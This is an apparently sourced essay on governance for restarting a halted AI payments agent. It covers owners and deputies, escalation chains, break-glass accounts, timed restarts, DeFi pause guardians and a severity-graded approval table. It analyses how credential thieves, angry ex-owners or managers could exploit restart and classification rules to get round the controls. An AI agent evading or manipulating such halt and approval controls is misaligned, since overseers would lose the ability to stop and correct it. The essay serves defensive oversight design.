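A deputy is a person named in advance to act when the owner cannot. London's Heathrow Airport needed one on 21 March 2025, when a substation fire cut its power. According to the BBC's *Heathrow chief asleep as airport closed*, the airport sent emergency alerts to chief executive Thomas Woldbye at 12:21 a.m. and 1:52 a.m., and a colleague rang him several times. He learned of the fire at about 6:45 a.m. The Independent quotes him telling the airport's inquiry that the phone on his bedside table had gone into silent mode without his noticing.

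Chief operating officer Javier Echave had already decided at 1:15 a.m. to suspend flights for the day. The inquiry judged that decision correct and advised the airport to consider a second way of reaching key people. A hasty stop is easier to defend than a hasty restart, but the case also shows that an owner can believe they are reachable when they are not. A company should occasionally ring the owner at night, without warning, to check.

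Somebody has to determine that the owner is unreachable before the deputy takes over. If the deputy decides this, the company has two people who can each act alone, with the 4% theft risk in the table. The restart system could instead try the owner by two routes for 30 minutes and accept the deputy's approval only if both fail. A thief with the deputy's credential would then also need the owner to be unreachable. If the thief gets one attempt at a random moment, the total risk is about 2.2% (2% + 98% × 2% × 10%). A patient thief will wait for the owner's holiday, so the true figure is between 2.2% and 4%. The system should also keep trying the owner after the deputy takes over, so that the owner can halt the agent again.

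The deputy needs the skill to carry out a restart as well as the authority. On the morning of the NATS failure, the engineers on site weren't qualified to perform a full restart. The qualified engineer was on call at home because of a public holiday. After remote repairs failed, that engineer took an hour and a half to arrive, and the full restart then failed too.

NATS didn't contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, until more than four hours after the failure, because NATS engineers were working through their escalation procedure one level at a time. Frequentis Comsoft believes it found the solution within 30 minutes of being contacted. The engineers' earlier work helped it rule out several causes, but NATS concluded that an earlier call would most likely have shortened the failure, and recommended setting a time or other criterion for making it. The list for the payments agent should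 likewise say when to call the software vendor and the bank, who can't approve a restart but may know what went wrong.

The Civil Aviation Authority's review also found that joint decision-making had left nobody accountable for managing the incident as a whole. This finding supports naming one person to coordinate the response, though not necessarily giving that person sole authority to restart.

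NATS estimated that having qualified people on site at all times would require 102 more engineering staff, at £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. This failure cost £75 million to £100 million, so the extra staff would pay for themselves only if they averted a failure of this size at least once every four to nine years. An engineer already on site would have shortened this one but not prevented it. According to the review, year-round cover might not be justified, but there was a case for extra cover in the busy summer months. A company with a payments agent could similarly have its deputy on call on the nights before payday.

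### When the owner has gone for good

A deputy covers for the owner at night or on holiday, but if the owner dies, resigns or is dismissed, somebody has to become the new owner. *The IETF Chair Has an Emergency Stand-In* (Eggert, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body, sets out who would stand in, and in what order, if the body's chair became incapacitated. A company could list successors for each agent's owner in the same way, so that nobody has to choose one while the agent is halted.

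Dismissing an owner needs more care than replacing one who has died, because a dismissed owner may be angry and still able to restart the agent. The company should cancel the old owner's credential and activate the successor's in one step, since a gap between the two would leave either nobody or the former employee able to restart it. A stand-in's authority should also end on a fixed date, because people forget to remove temporary permissions, as happened before the Ronin theft.

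Whoever appoints the successor gains some control over restarts. A manager who wants the payments to go out by 9 a.m. could replace an owner who refuses to restart the agent with someone who will. The company can guard against this by naming the successor in advance and requiring a second senior person to agree to any change of owner while the agent is halted.

Approval systems can also run out of approvers. Microsoft warns customers of its Entra directory that a company can lock itself out this way. The risk arises when top administrators have no standing powers and must get approval each time they need them. If the company selects no approvers, or somebody deletes all of them from the directory, nobody can approve the administrators' requests.

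### Break-glass access

Companies prepare for lockouts with break-glass access, a sealed emergency credential that bypasses the normal approval rule and raises an alarm when used. Microsoft's detailed advice on such accounts applies to restarts because an Entra administrator can re-enable a disabled agent.

- Keep at least two emergency accounts, and don't tie them to any one person or to an employee's phone.
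- Use a different login method from the one administrators normally use, so that one failure doesn't disable both.
- Store the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places.
- Exempt the accounts from rules that could block a login in an emergency.
- Send an alert whenever anyone uses an account, and review each use afterwards.
- Test the accounts at least every 90 days and after staff changes.

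Each of these makes the account more likely to work, but some also make it more dangerous. An account without a named owner weakens accountability, so Microsoft also allows individual emergency accounts for each administrator. The exemption removes checks that might have stopped someone using stolen credentials. An alert sent at 3 a.m. may go unseen because it goes to the same people who weren't answering their phones.

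A bypass can also undo most of the protection a quorum provides. Suppose each emergency credential has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year. Adding two of them to a two-of-three rule raises the total risk from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The company can limit this by requiring two people to open the safe. It can also allow the emergency account to register a replacement approver but not to clear a halt. The replacement would then have to review the evidence like any other approver.

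### The designation chain

Sato's draft on human escalation sets out a procedure for working through a list of people, which it calls a designation chain. The procedure applies whenever an agent has to wait for a human decision, and could be used after a halt.

1. The control software blocks the agent from changing anything and sends a signed request to the first person on the list. The agent can't see who is on it.
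2. That person has a fixed time to answer, which can't be less than 60 seconds. If the message can't be delivered, the software moves on at once.
3. Anyone who needs longer may defer once, by no more than their original time.
4. If the time runs out, the software notifies the next person within 30 seconds, unless the company has chosen another outcome in advance.
5. If nobody on the list decides, the software either suspends the work, which is the default, or ends the agent's session and revokes its authority.

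If three people each have ten minutes to respond and none of them does, the chain runs out in about 31 minutes. At the minimum setting it runs out in four, which is hardly enough time for one person to wake up. If an agent halts at 2:00 a.m., a company that has chosen to end the session when nobody responds could lose the agent's unfinished work at 2:04 because all three people were asleep.

The draft does let a company have its software approve an action automatically when one person doesn't answer in time, provided the company's other policies allow it. Sato forbids this for any action the company has classed as high-value, and it is never allowed once the whole chain has failed to answer. Restarting the payments agent should clearly count as high-value, because otherwise a thief could restart it by keeping the owner's phone busy.

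The software also checks whether the company still wants the task done. If the company cancels the project while the request is waiting, the session ends and a later approval can't restart it. Sato requires a second person on the list wherever the draft's fatigue rule applies, because that rule can require the first person to rest.

Each extra person on the chain adds a credential to steal, as does a deputy who can act alone. An attacker can also exploit the waiting state. Anyone who can make an agent ask for help can keep it idle, so the draft limits how often one session may trigger these requests. In the hardest case, a suspended agent stays suspended until a person resolves the matter through a "governance recovery process", but Sato doesn't specify who that person is.

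### Restarting on a timer

Stock exchanges resume trading after some emergency halts without anyone deciding that it is safe. On four days in March 2020, the S&P 500 index fell by 7%, which triggered an automatic pause called a circuit breaker. American exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes and then reopened.

A timer makes sense for a stock exchange because the pause itself may help. The exchange's computers are working, and the problem is panic. Fifteen minutes lets traders read the news, correct mistakes and find buyers, and knowing when trading will resume gives them one less thing to worry about. But pauses don't always work. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On two days that week, the market reopened and reached the 7% limit within minutes, perhaps because investors rushed to sell before it closed.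 The authorities dropped the scheme.

Waiting doesn't fix an unexplained fault. In the NATS failure, the processing software shut down before it could acknowledge the flight plan that triggered the fault, so a separate message system kept the plan at the front of its queue. Every time engineers reconnected the two systems, the same plan arrived and caused another shutdown. The backup had already failed in the same way, within 20 seconds of the plan's arrival, because it ran identical software. A 15-minute timer would have reconnected the systems about 17 times, without success, before engineers isolated the plan at 12:58 p.m.

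NATS was fortunate that its software failed safely each time. The payments agent might send money before the automatic rule stopped it again. If each restart let $5,000 through, a timer that restarted the agent every 15 minutes from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. could lose $120,000.

Restarting on a timer is reasonable when the company knows what caused the halt and that the cause will pass. If the agent halted because the bank's payment service was down for maintenance until 4 a.m., a restart at 4:15 needs little judgement, though the system should first check that the service is back. For any other halt, it is better to have the timer call the next person on the list.

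### Making the wait cheaper

Loosening the restart rule is one response to an expensive delay. Another is to arrange matters so that the delay costs less.

Staff can do the most urgent work by hand. During the failure, NATS could enter about 60 flight plans an hour manually, compared with the 800 its software handled at busy times, so it concentrated on aircraft already in the air. Matching 80% of the software's capacity would have taken about 200 more staff in the busiest seven months, at £10.75 million a year, and NATS expected more errors. Manual work can therefore replace only a small part of what an agent does. For the payments agent, that part might be wages and a few overdue invoices, which the finance department could pay through the bank under its usual two-signature rule.

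A company can also choose what state an agent's work is left in when it halts. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, where they could wait for hours without blocking a traffic lane, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The payments agent could similarly finish or cancel each transfer before it stops, where the emergency allows, so that no payments are left half-completed overnight.

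Waymo also changed its software to give the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the company had plenty of evidence about a situation it understood. Nobody has comparable evidence about an agent that has just started paying strangers for unknown reasons.

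## Setting the restart rule by the severity of the halt

The payments agent might halt twenty times a year because a large but genuine invoice exceeds its spending limit, and once because a thief has the owner's password. If the owner could always restart the agent alone, the thief could too, but requiring the finance director's approval for every restart would interrupt the director over each large invoice. Supporters of a graded rule would therefore let many people stop the agent, leave restarts after ordinary halts to the owner, and require more approvers or outside evidence after more serious ones.

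### Pause guardians

The clearest working precedent comes from decentralised finance (DeFi). DeFi services lend and exchange cryptocurrency through programs on a blockchain, and holders of a service's tokens vote on changes to those programs. Because a vote takes days and a theft can take minutes, many services let a small group pause the programs without a vote.

Compound, a lending service, has a group called the pause guardian, which *When is a DAO Decentralized? (2023)* describes as four to six people chosen by the community. According to Compound's documentation, the guardian in the service's second version can switch off new deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations (forced sales of a borrower's collateral when it no longer covers the loan), but can't switch them back on. That requires a vote of token holders, with two days of review, three of voting and a two-day wait, so a paused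 function stays off for at least a week. Customers can still withdraw deposits and repay loans.

In the design that OpenZeppelin (2019) audited, the guardian could both pause and unpause immediately. Compound's developers then removed its power to unpause. Gearbox's *Pausable/Unpausable admin* recommends a similar split for its lending service, where one person's key may be enough to pause but unpausing should take several signatures.

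Other services have no such split. Blockworks' *Token Transparency* (2026) reports that Compound's token holders voted in December 2025 to retire the second version. In its replacement, a single function turns operations off or on, and Compound's *Governance* lists both the guardian and the token holders' governing contract as able to use it. Aave, another lending service, also lets its emergency administrator pause and unpause. A seven-member group called the guardian holds that role. Any four members can restart the service, and token holders can replace the group.

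### A fast recovery and a slow one

In September 2025, a thief tricked a customer of the lending service Venus into giving up control of an account and took about $13 million. Venus paused the whole service 20 minutes later, according to The Block's *Venus Protocol returns $11 million in crypto to phishing victim*. Within 12 hours it had checked its software, which the thief had not broken into, and recovered the funds. DL News reports that the pause kept the thief from laundering the money and that an emergency vote approved liquidating the thief's position and returning the stolen money.

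The split helped because the team could stop everything before anyone knew how to remedy the theft. But the plan received approval from only five wallets, so the supposedly wider decision was about as narrow as one made by a company quorum.

Aave's recovery in November 2023 was much slower. On 4 November, after a report of a security flaw, Aave paused its second version on the Ethereum blockchain and restricted some assets in its third version elsewhere. The guardian had the power to unpause, but the repairs needed votes. According to *Aave v2/v3 security incident 04/11/2023 (2023)*, a thread on Aave's forum, the first proposal was submitted that night and was due to take effect on 10 November. It would close the security hole without reopening anything. Developers submitted the fuller repair on 6 November. CryptoSlate's *Aave unpauses V2 and V3 markets after addressing critical security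 bug* reports that the third version reopened on 12 November and the second on 13 November, nine days after the pause. Approving the fuller repair, which the developers had already written, took about six of those days.

Gauntlet's *Aave v2/v3 Security Incident Risk Analysis* (2023) warned that while the pause lasted, borrowers couldn't repay loans or add collateral, and nobody could liquidate loans that went bad, so Aave might be left with unpaid debts. Ending the pause was risky too, because borrowers whose collateral had lost value in the meantime could be liquidated immediately. For its second version, Aave added a grace period in which borrowers could repay but couldn't be liquidated.

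The payments agent needs a similar precaution. If staff pay overdue invoices by hand during a long halt, somebody has to remove those invoices from the agent's queue before the restart, or the agent will pay them again.

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, compared 52 emergency interventions whose details they could verify. Small groups of key holders typically contained the problem in about 30 minutes and delegated committees in 60 to 90 minutes, while votes took days or weeks. These times measure how fast each group can stop a loss, so they say little about who should end the halt. The same is true of the formula they propose for choosing an emergency power:

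expected cost = cost of having the power + Σ probability of each attack × (time to contain it × damage per hour + disruption)

Elem and Talmon count the disruption once, however long the pause lasts, because they think a three-hour pause isn't three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. That may be reasonable for choosing who can stop a service, but for a restart, the disruption term should grow with the length of the halt. The restart rule largely determines that length, and Aave's borrowers ran more risk with each day they couldn't repay.

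### Precedents for grading

Most pause guardians follow one procedure for every emergency. The lending service Euler comes closer to a graded rule. After a guardian pauses the part of the service that creates and upgrades its lending vaults, Euler's documentation sets out one path for a false alarm and another for a genuine threat. After a false alarm, an "unpause administrator" restores everything as it was.

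When an attacker stole from Kelp DAO, which issues a token called rsETH, Aave graded its response by what it restricted. The attacker took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, at 17:35 UTC on 18 April 2026 and used most of it as collateral for loans from Aave. At 18:52, the guardian began freezing rsETH, which blocked new deposits and new loans against the token but let existing borrowers repay. About 31 hours later, according to *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026) (2026)*, the guardian extended the freeze to WETH, a much more widely used token, in six of its markets.

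Normal service also returned in steps. Kelp said it would reopen withdrawals after putting back a first instalment of the missing tokens, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO, Aave to resume rsETH operations*. Aave restored the full borrowing power of WETH on 17 May, according to Crowdfund Insider's *DeFi Protocol Aave Reinstates WETH Borrowing Capacity Across Key Markets* (2026). The delay affected other services too. *Kelp Incident Review* describes an investment product, EarnETH, that stayed closed to deposits and withdrawals for 27 days.

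### A worked rule with three classes

The illustrative scheme below applies these ideas to the payments agent. Its figures are invented, and no company is known to use it.

| | Spending limit tripped | Unexplained behaviour | Suspected compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The agent exceeds its limit, and every recipient was on the approved list before the halt | Any halt that fits neither of the other classes | Signs that someone else has used the owner's credential or altered the control system |
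| Who clears the halt | The owner, or the deputy if the owner doesn't answer within 30 minutes | The owner and either the finance director or the head of security | The finance director and the head of security, without the owner |
| Evidence | The invoices match orders, and no bank details have changed | Separate checks by both approvers, and a clean run on 300 past invoices | An outside security firm's report on the control system, the bank's own transfer records, and a review of everything the suspect credential authorised |
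| Time limit on the run | Midnight | 6 p.m. the same day | Four hours, renewable |
| Permissions on return | The usual ones, plus the invoices named in the approval | Previously approved suppliers only, up to $20,000 a day | The agent prepares payments, and staff send them |

In every class, the restart must follow within 30 minutes of the approval, and the agent halts again when its run expires.

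Some DeFi designs put the time limit on the halt instead. A committee at Lido, which manages customers' cryptocurrency deposits, can pause withdrawals only temporarily, while token holders investigate and vote on a repair. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens (2021)* proposes a "safe pause" that any trustee can trigger but ends at a fixed deadline, after which nobody can trigger another for some time. These limits protect customers from a trustee who would lock up their money indefinitely, but on the payments agent they would let a thief wait until the halt ended.

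### The 2 a.m. halt in each class

The same alert could belong in any of the three classes, depending on what staff find.

Suppose the finance department checked the new supplier's bank details on Friday and added it to the approved list. Its first invoices come to $62,000, which exceeds the agent's $50,000 daily spending limit and triggers a halt. The night-shift engineer calls the owner at 2:05 a.m. The owner compares the invoices with the orders, clears the halt at 2:25 and restarts the agent at 2:30. Nobody else has to wake up, and the suppliers get their money before 9 a.m.

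**Unexplained behaviour.** Now suppose the supplier isn't on the list. The owner remembers signing a contract with a company of a similar name, which might explain the transfers but doesn't prove that the accounts are genuine. The finance director answers the phone at 7 a.m. and calls the supplier at 8, using a number from the purchasing department's records, while the owner runs the test on past invoices. Both record their approval of the restart, and the agent is working again by 8:45 with the lower daily limit. The new supplier's invoices stay on hold until somebody adds the supplier to the list. The halt costs the company about $2,000 in late fees, as assumed earlier.

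**Suspected compromise.** In the last version, the log shows that the owner's account added the supplier at 1:50 a.m. from an unfamiliar computer. The owner's credential immediately stops counting toward a restart, even if the owner calls to say all is well. The finance director and the head of security take over, and the outside firm needs two days to examine the control system. Meanwhile, staff pay wages manually through the bank. On the third day the agent is restarted, preparing payments for staff to send.

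The unfamiliar computer may turn out to be the owner's new laptop. The company would then have lost two days and paid the firm's fee because of a false alarm, which it can accept occasionally but not every month.

### Who decides the class

A restart rule based on severity is only as secure as the procedure for classifying halts. The owner can clear a tripped spending limit alone, so a thief with the owner's password could restart the agent after any halt classified that way. A thief who also controls the agent could trip the limit on purpose.

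Suppose again that a thief has a 2% chance of stealing the owner's credential in a given year. If the owner's account can set the halt's severity class, the risk of a malicious restart stays at 2%, and the stricter classes add no protection. If someone else sets the class and misclassifies one compromise in ten as an ordinary halt, the risk falls to 0.2% (2% × 10%), before counting theft of the other approvers' credentials.

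Elem and Talmon point to an old dispute about whether a state of emergency begins when some measurable threshold is crossed or when an institution declares it. The restart rule for the payments agent can use both methods. Software assigns each halt a provisional severity class based on signs listed in advance, such as a recipient who isn't on the approved list. The night-shift engineer, or anyone else involved, can raise the class by naming a sign the software missed. Only the head of security can lower it, and has to record the new fact that justifies it.

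Elem and Talmon also recommend publishing the criteria before any incident and combining them in a weighted score. Publishing them is sensible, but a score is a poor fit here because nine reassuring signs could outweigh one altered log, which should be enough on its own to put the halt in the top severity class.

No list of halts will cover every case, so a halt that nobody foresaw should count as unexplained until somebody explains it. Compound's guardian, for example, could switch off four functions, but distributing reward tokens was not one of them when a faulty update put 280,000 of those tokens at risk. The team removed the option to claim the tokens from its website, but users could still claim them by using the program directly.

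Pressure to lower the halt's severity class will grow as 9 a.m. approaches. The owner's manager can push for a downgrade without asking anyone to break the rule, by suggesting that the halt was "really" a spending problem. Requiring a new fact before any downgrade makes this harder, provided the head of security doesn't report to the same manager. The company can also check every few months how often agents halted again within a day of a downgrade.

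Classes can also drift upwards. Elem and Talmon cite Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948. A head of security who gets the blame for bad restarts but not for delays has a reason to leave every halt in the top class. The scheme could require the head of security to justify the top class to a senior manager each day. If the justification is weak, the halt drops to the middle class, where a restart still needs two approvers.

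Letting many people stop the agent also makes it easier to misuse a halt. A contributor to *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a discussion on OpenZeppelin's forum, objects that somebody could time a pause to hurt a particular person. OpenZeppelin's audit describes how a guardian with a risky loan from Compound might profit by pausing liquidations just as the loan went bad. An employee with a grudge could similarly halt the payments agent on the morning a particular supplier is due to be paid. Under the graded rule, the owner could soon restart the agent unless the employee also reported a compromise. The head of security should therefore review any such report within an hour, and the log should show who made it.

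### Who may change the rule

An owner who can't clear a severe halt alone might still be able to edit the table. Moving "recipient not on the approved list" from the middle severity class to the first, or raising the spending limit, would take a few seconds.

OpenZeppelin found this kind of weakness in Compound's original design. To replace the guardian, the administrator proposed a successor, who then had to accept. Between those two steps, a rogue guardian could propose an accomplice and keep control. Compound changed the procedure so that the administrator alone replaces the guardian in one step.

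Requiring several approvals for every small change would be tiresome. Aave's compromise is to let specialists called risk stewards adjust certain settings within fixed limits without a vote. According to Aave's description, a steward may raise the cap on deposits of an asset by up to 50% once every five days. Because these increases compound, a steward who used the full allowance six times in a month could raise the cap more than elevenfold (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4), so there should also be a limit on the total increase.

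For the payments agent, the owner could tighten the rule at any time. The owner could also raise the spending limit by up to 10% a month, to a maximum of $60,000 a day. Any further loosening would need approval from both the finance director and the head of security, and would take effect after two days, the same wait that Compound imposes after a vote. Nobody should be able to loosen the rule while the agent is halted, because people most want to loosen it then and a thief may be using one of their accounts.

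Setting the restart rule by severity reduces the sole owner's authority. The owner may clear ordinary halts alone, but the people who control the severity table decide which halts are ordinary, so the owner's authority is only delegated.

### Confusion during an emergency

Three severity classes are harder to remember at 2 a.m. than one rule. During Aave's pause in 2023, customers had to distinguish "paused" assets, on which nobody could do anything, from "frozen" ones, and could lose money if they guessed wrong. Someone had to explain on the forum thread whether borrowers could face liquidation, and the advice differed between the two versions of the service.

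A company can reduce mistakes by naming the classes after what staff will see, and by printing the table on one page with phone numbers beside it. If two people disagree about the class, the stricter class should apply until the head of security decides. The software should display the class and block any restart that lacks the right approvals, so a tired engineer doesn't have to remember which ones are needed.

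Even so, a firm with one agent and two halts a year may be better off with a single rule. Requiring two approvers every time might take the finance director an hour a year. Grading the rule by severity is worthwhile when ordinary halts are common enough for the stricter rule to become a burden.

### Consultation and binding approval

Defenders of sole authority argue that the owner can simply call the finance director about the supplier and the head of security about the login, then decide. The company gets their knowledge without letting an absent or overcautious colleague keep the agent halted, and one person still answers for the result.

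Aave's restart in 2023 is an example of advice that worked. Its risk advisers recommended a three-hour grace period for one asset, and the guardian set it a few minutes longer to fit the circumstances. A forum update had warned customers that practical matters might shift the time. Giving the advisers a veto over such a small change would have served no purpose.

Supporters of a quorum reply that an owner who consults others doesn't have to follow their advice. In 2026, a member of Aave's forum challenged the decision to unfreeze WETH, arguing that it would let well-equipped customers withdraw first and leave the rest with larger losses. The member could ask for reasons but had no power to stop the decision. Likewise, an owner under pressure at 8:45 can listen to the finance director's warning and still restart the agent.

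How much this matters depends on how often the owner takes the advice. In the earlier example, an owner working alone missed 20% of faults, and a second approver who checked separately caught 80% of those, leaving 4%. If the second person can only advise, and the owner heeds three warnings in four, the share missed is 8% (20% × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75)). Consultation then gives most of the benefit of a second approver, and it blocks fewer safe restarts because the owner can overrule a mistaken objection. If the owner heeds one warning in four, the share missed falls only to 16%.

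These figures apply to an honest owner. A thief with the owner's credential won't consult anyone, and a dishonest owner will consult others and then ignore their advice. In the most severe class of halt, where the owner's account is in doubt, consultation can't replace approval by other people. The owner hardly needs advice to restart an agent that tripped a spending limit.

The two sides disagree mainly about halts of middle severity. For these, a company that trusts the agent's owner to listen could replace the second approval with a duty to consult. The owner would have to write down any objection, and the reason for overruling it, before clearing the halt. An auditor could later count the overruled objections and check how many proved right. The company could also let a written objection delay the restart by two hours, so that the objector has time to reach the owner's superior. If the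 superior can forbid the restart, an objection can lead to a veto.
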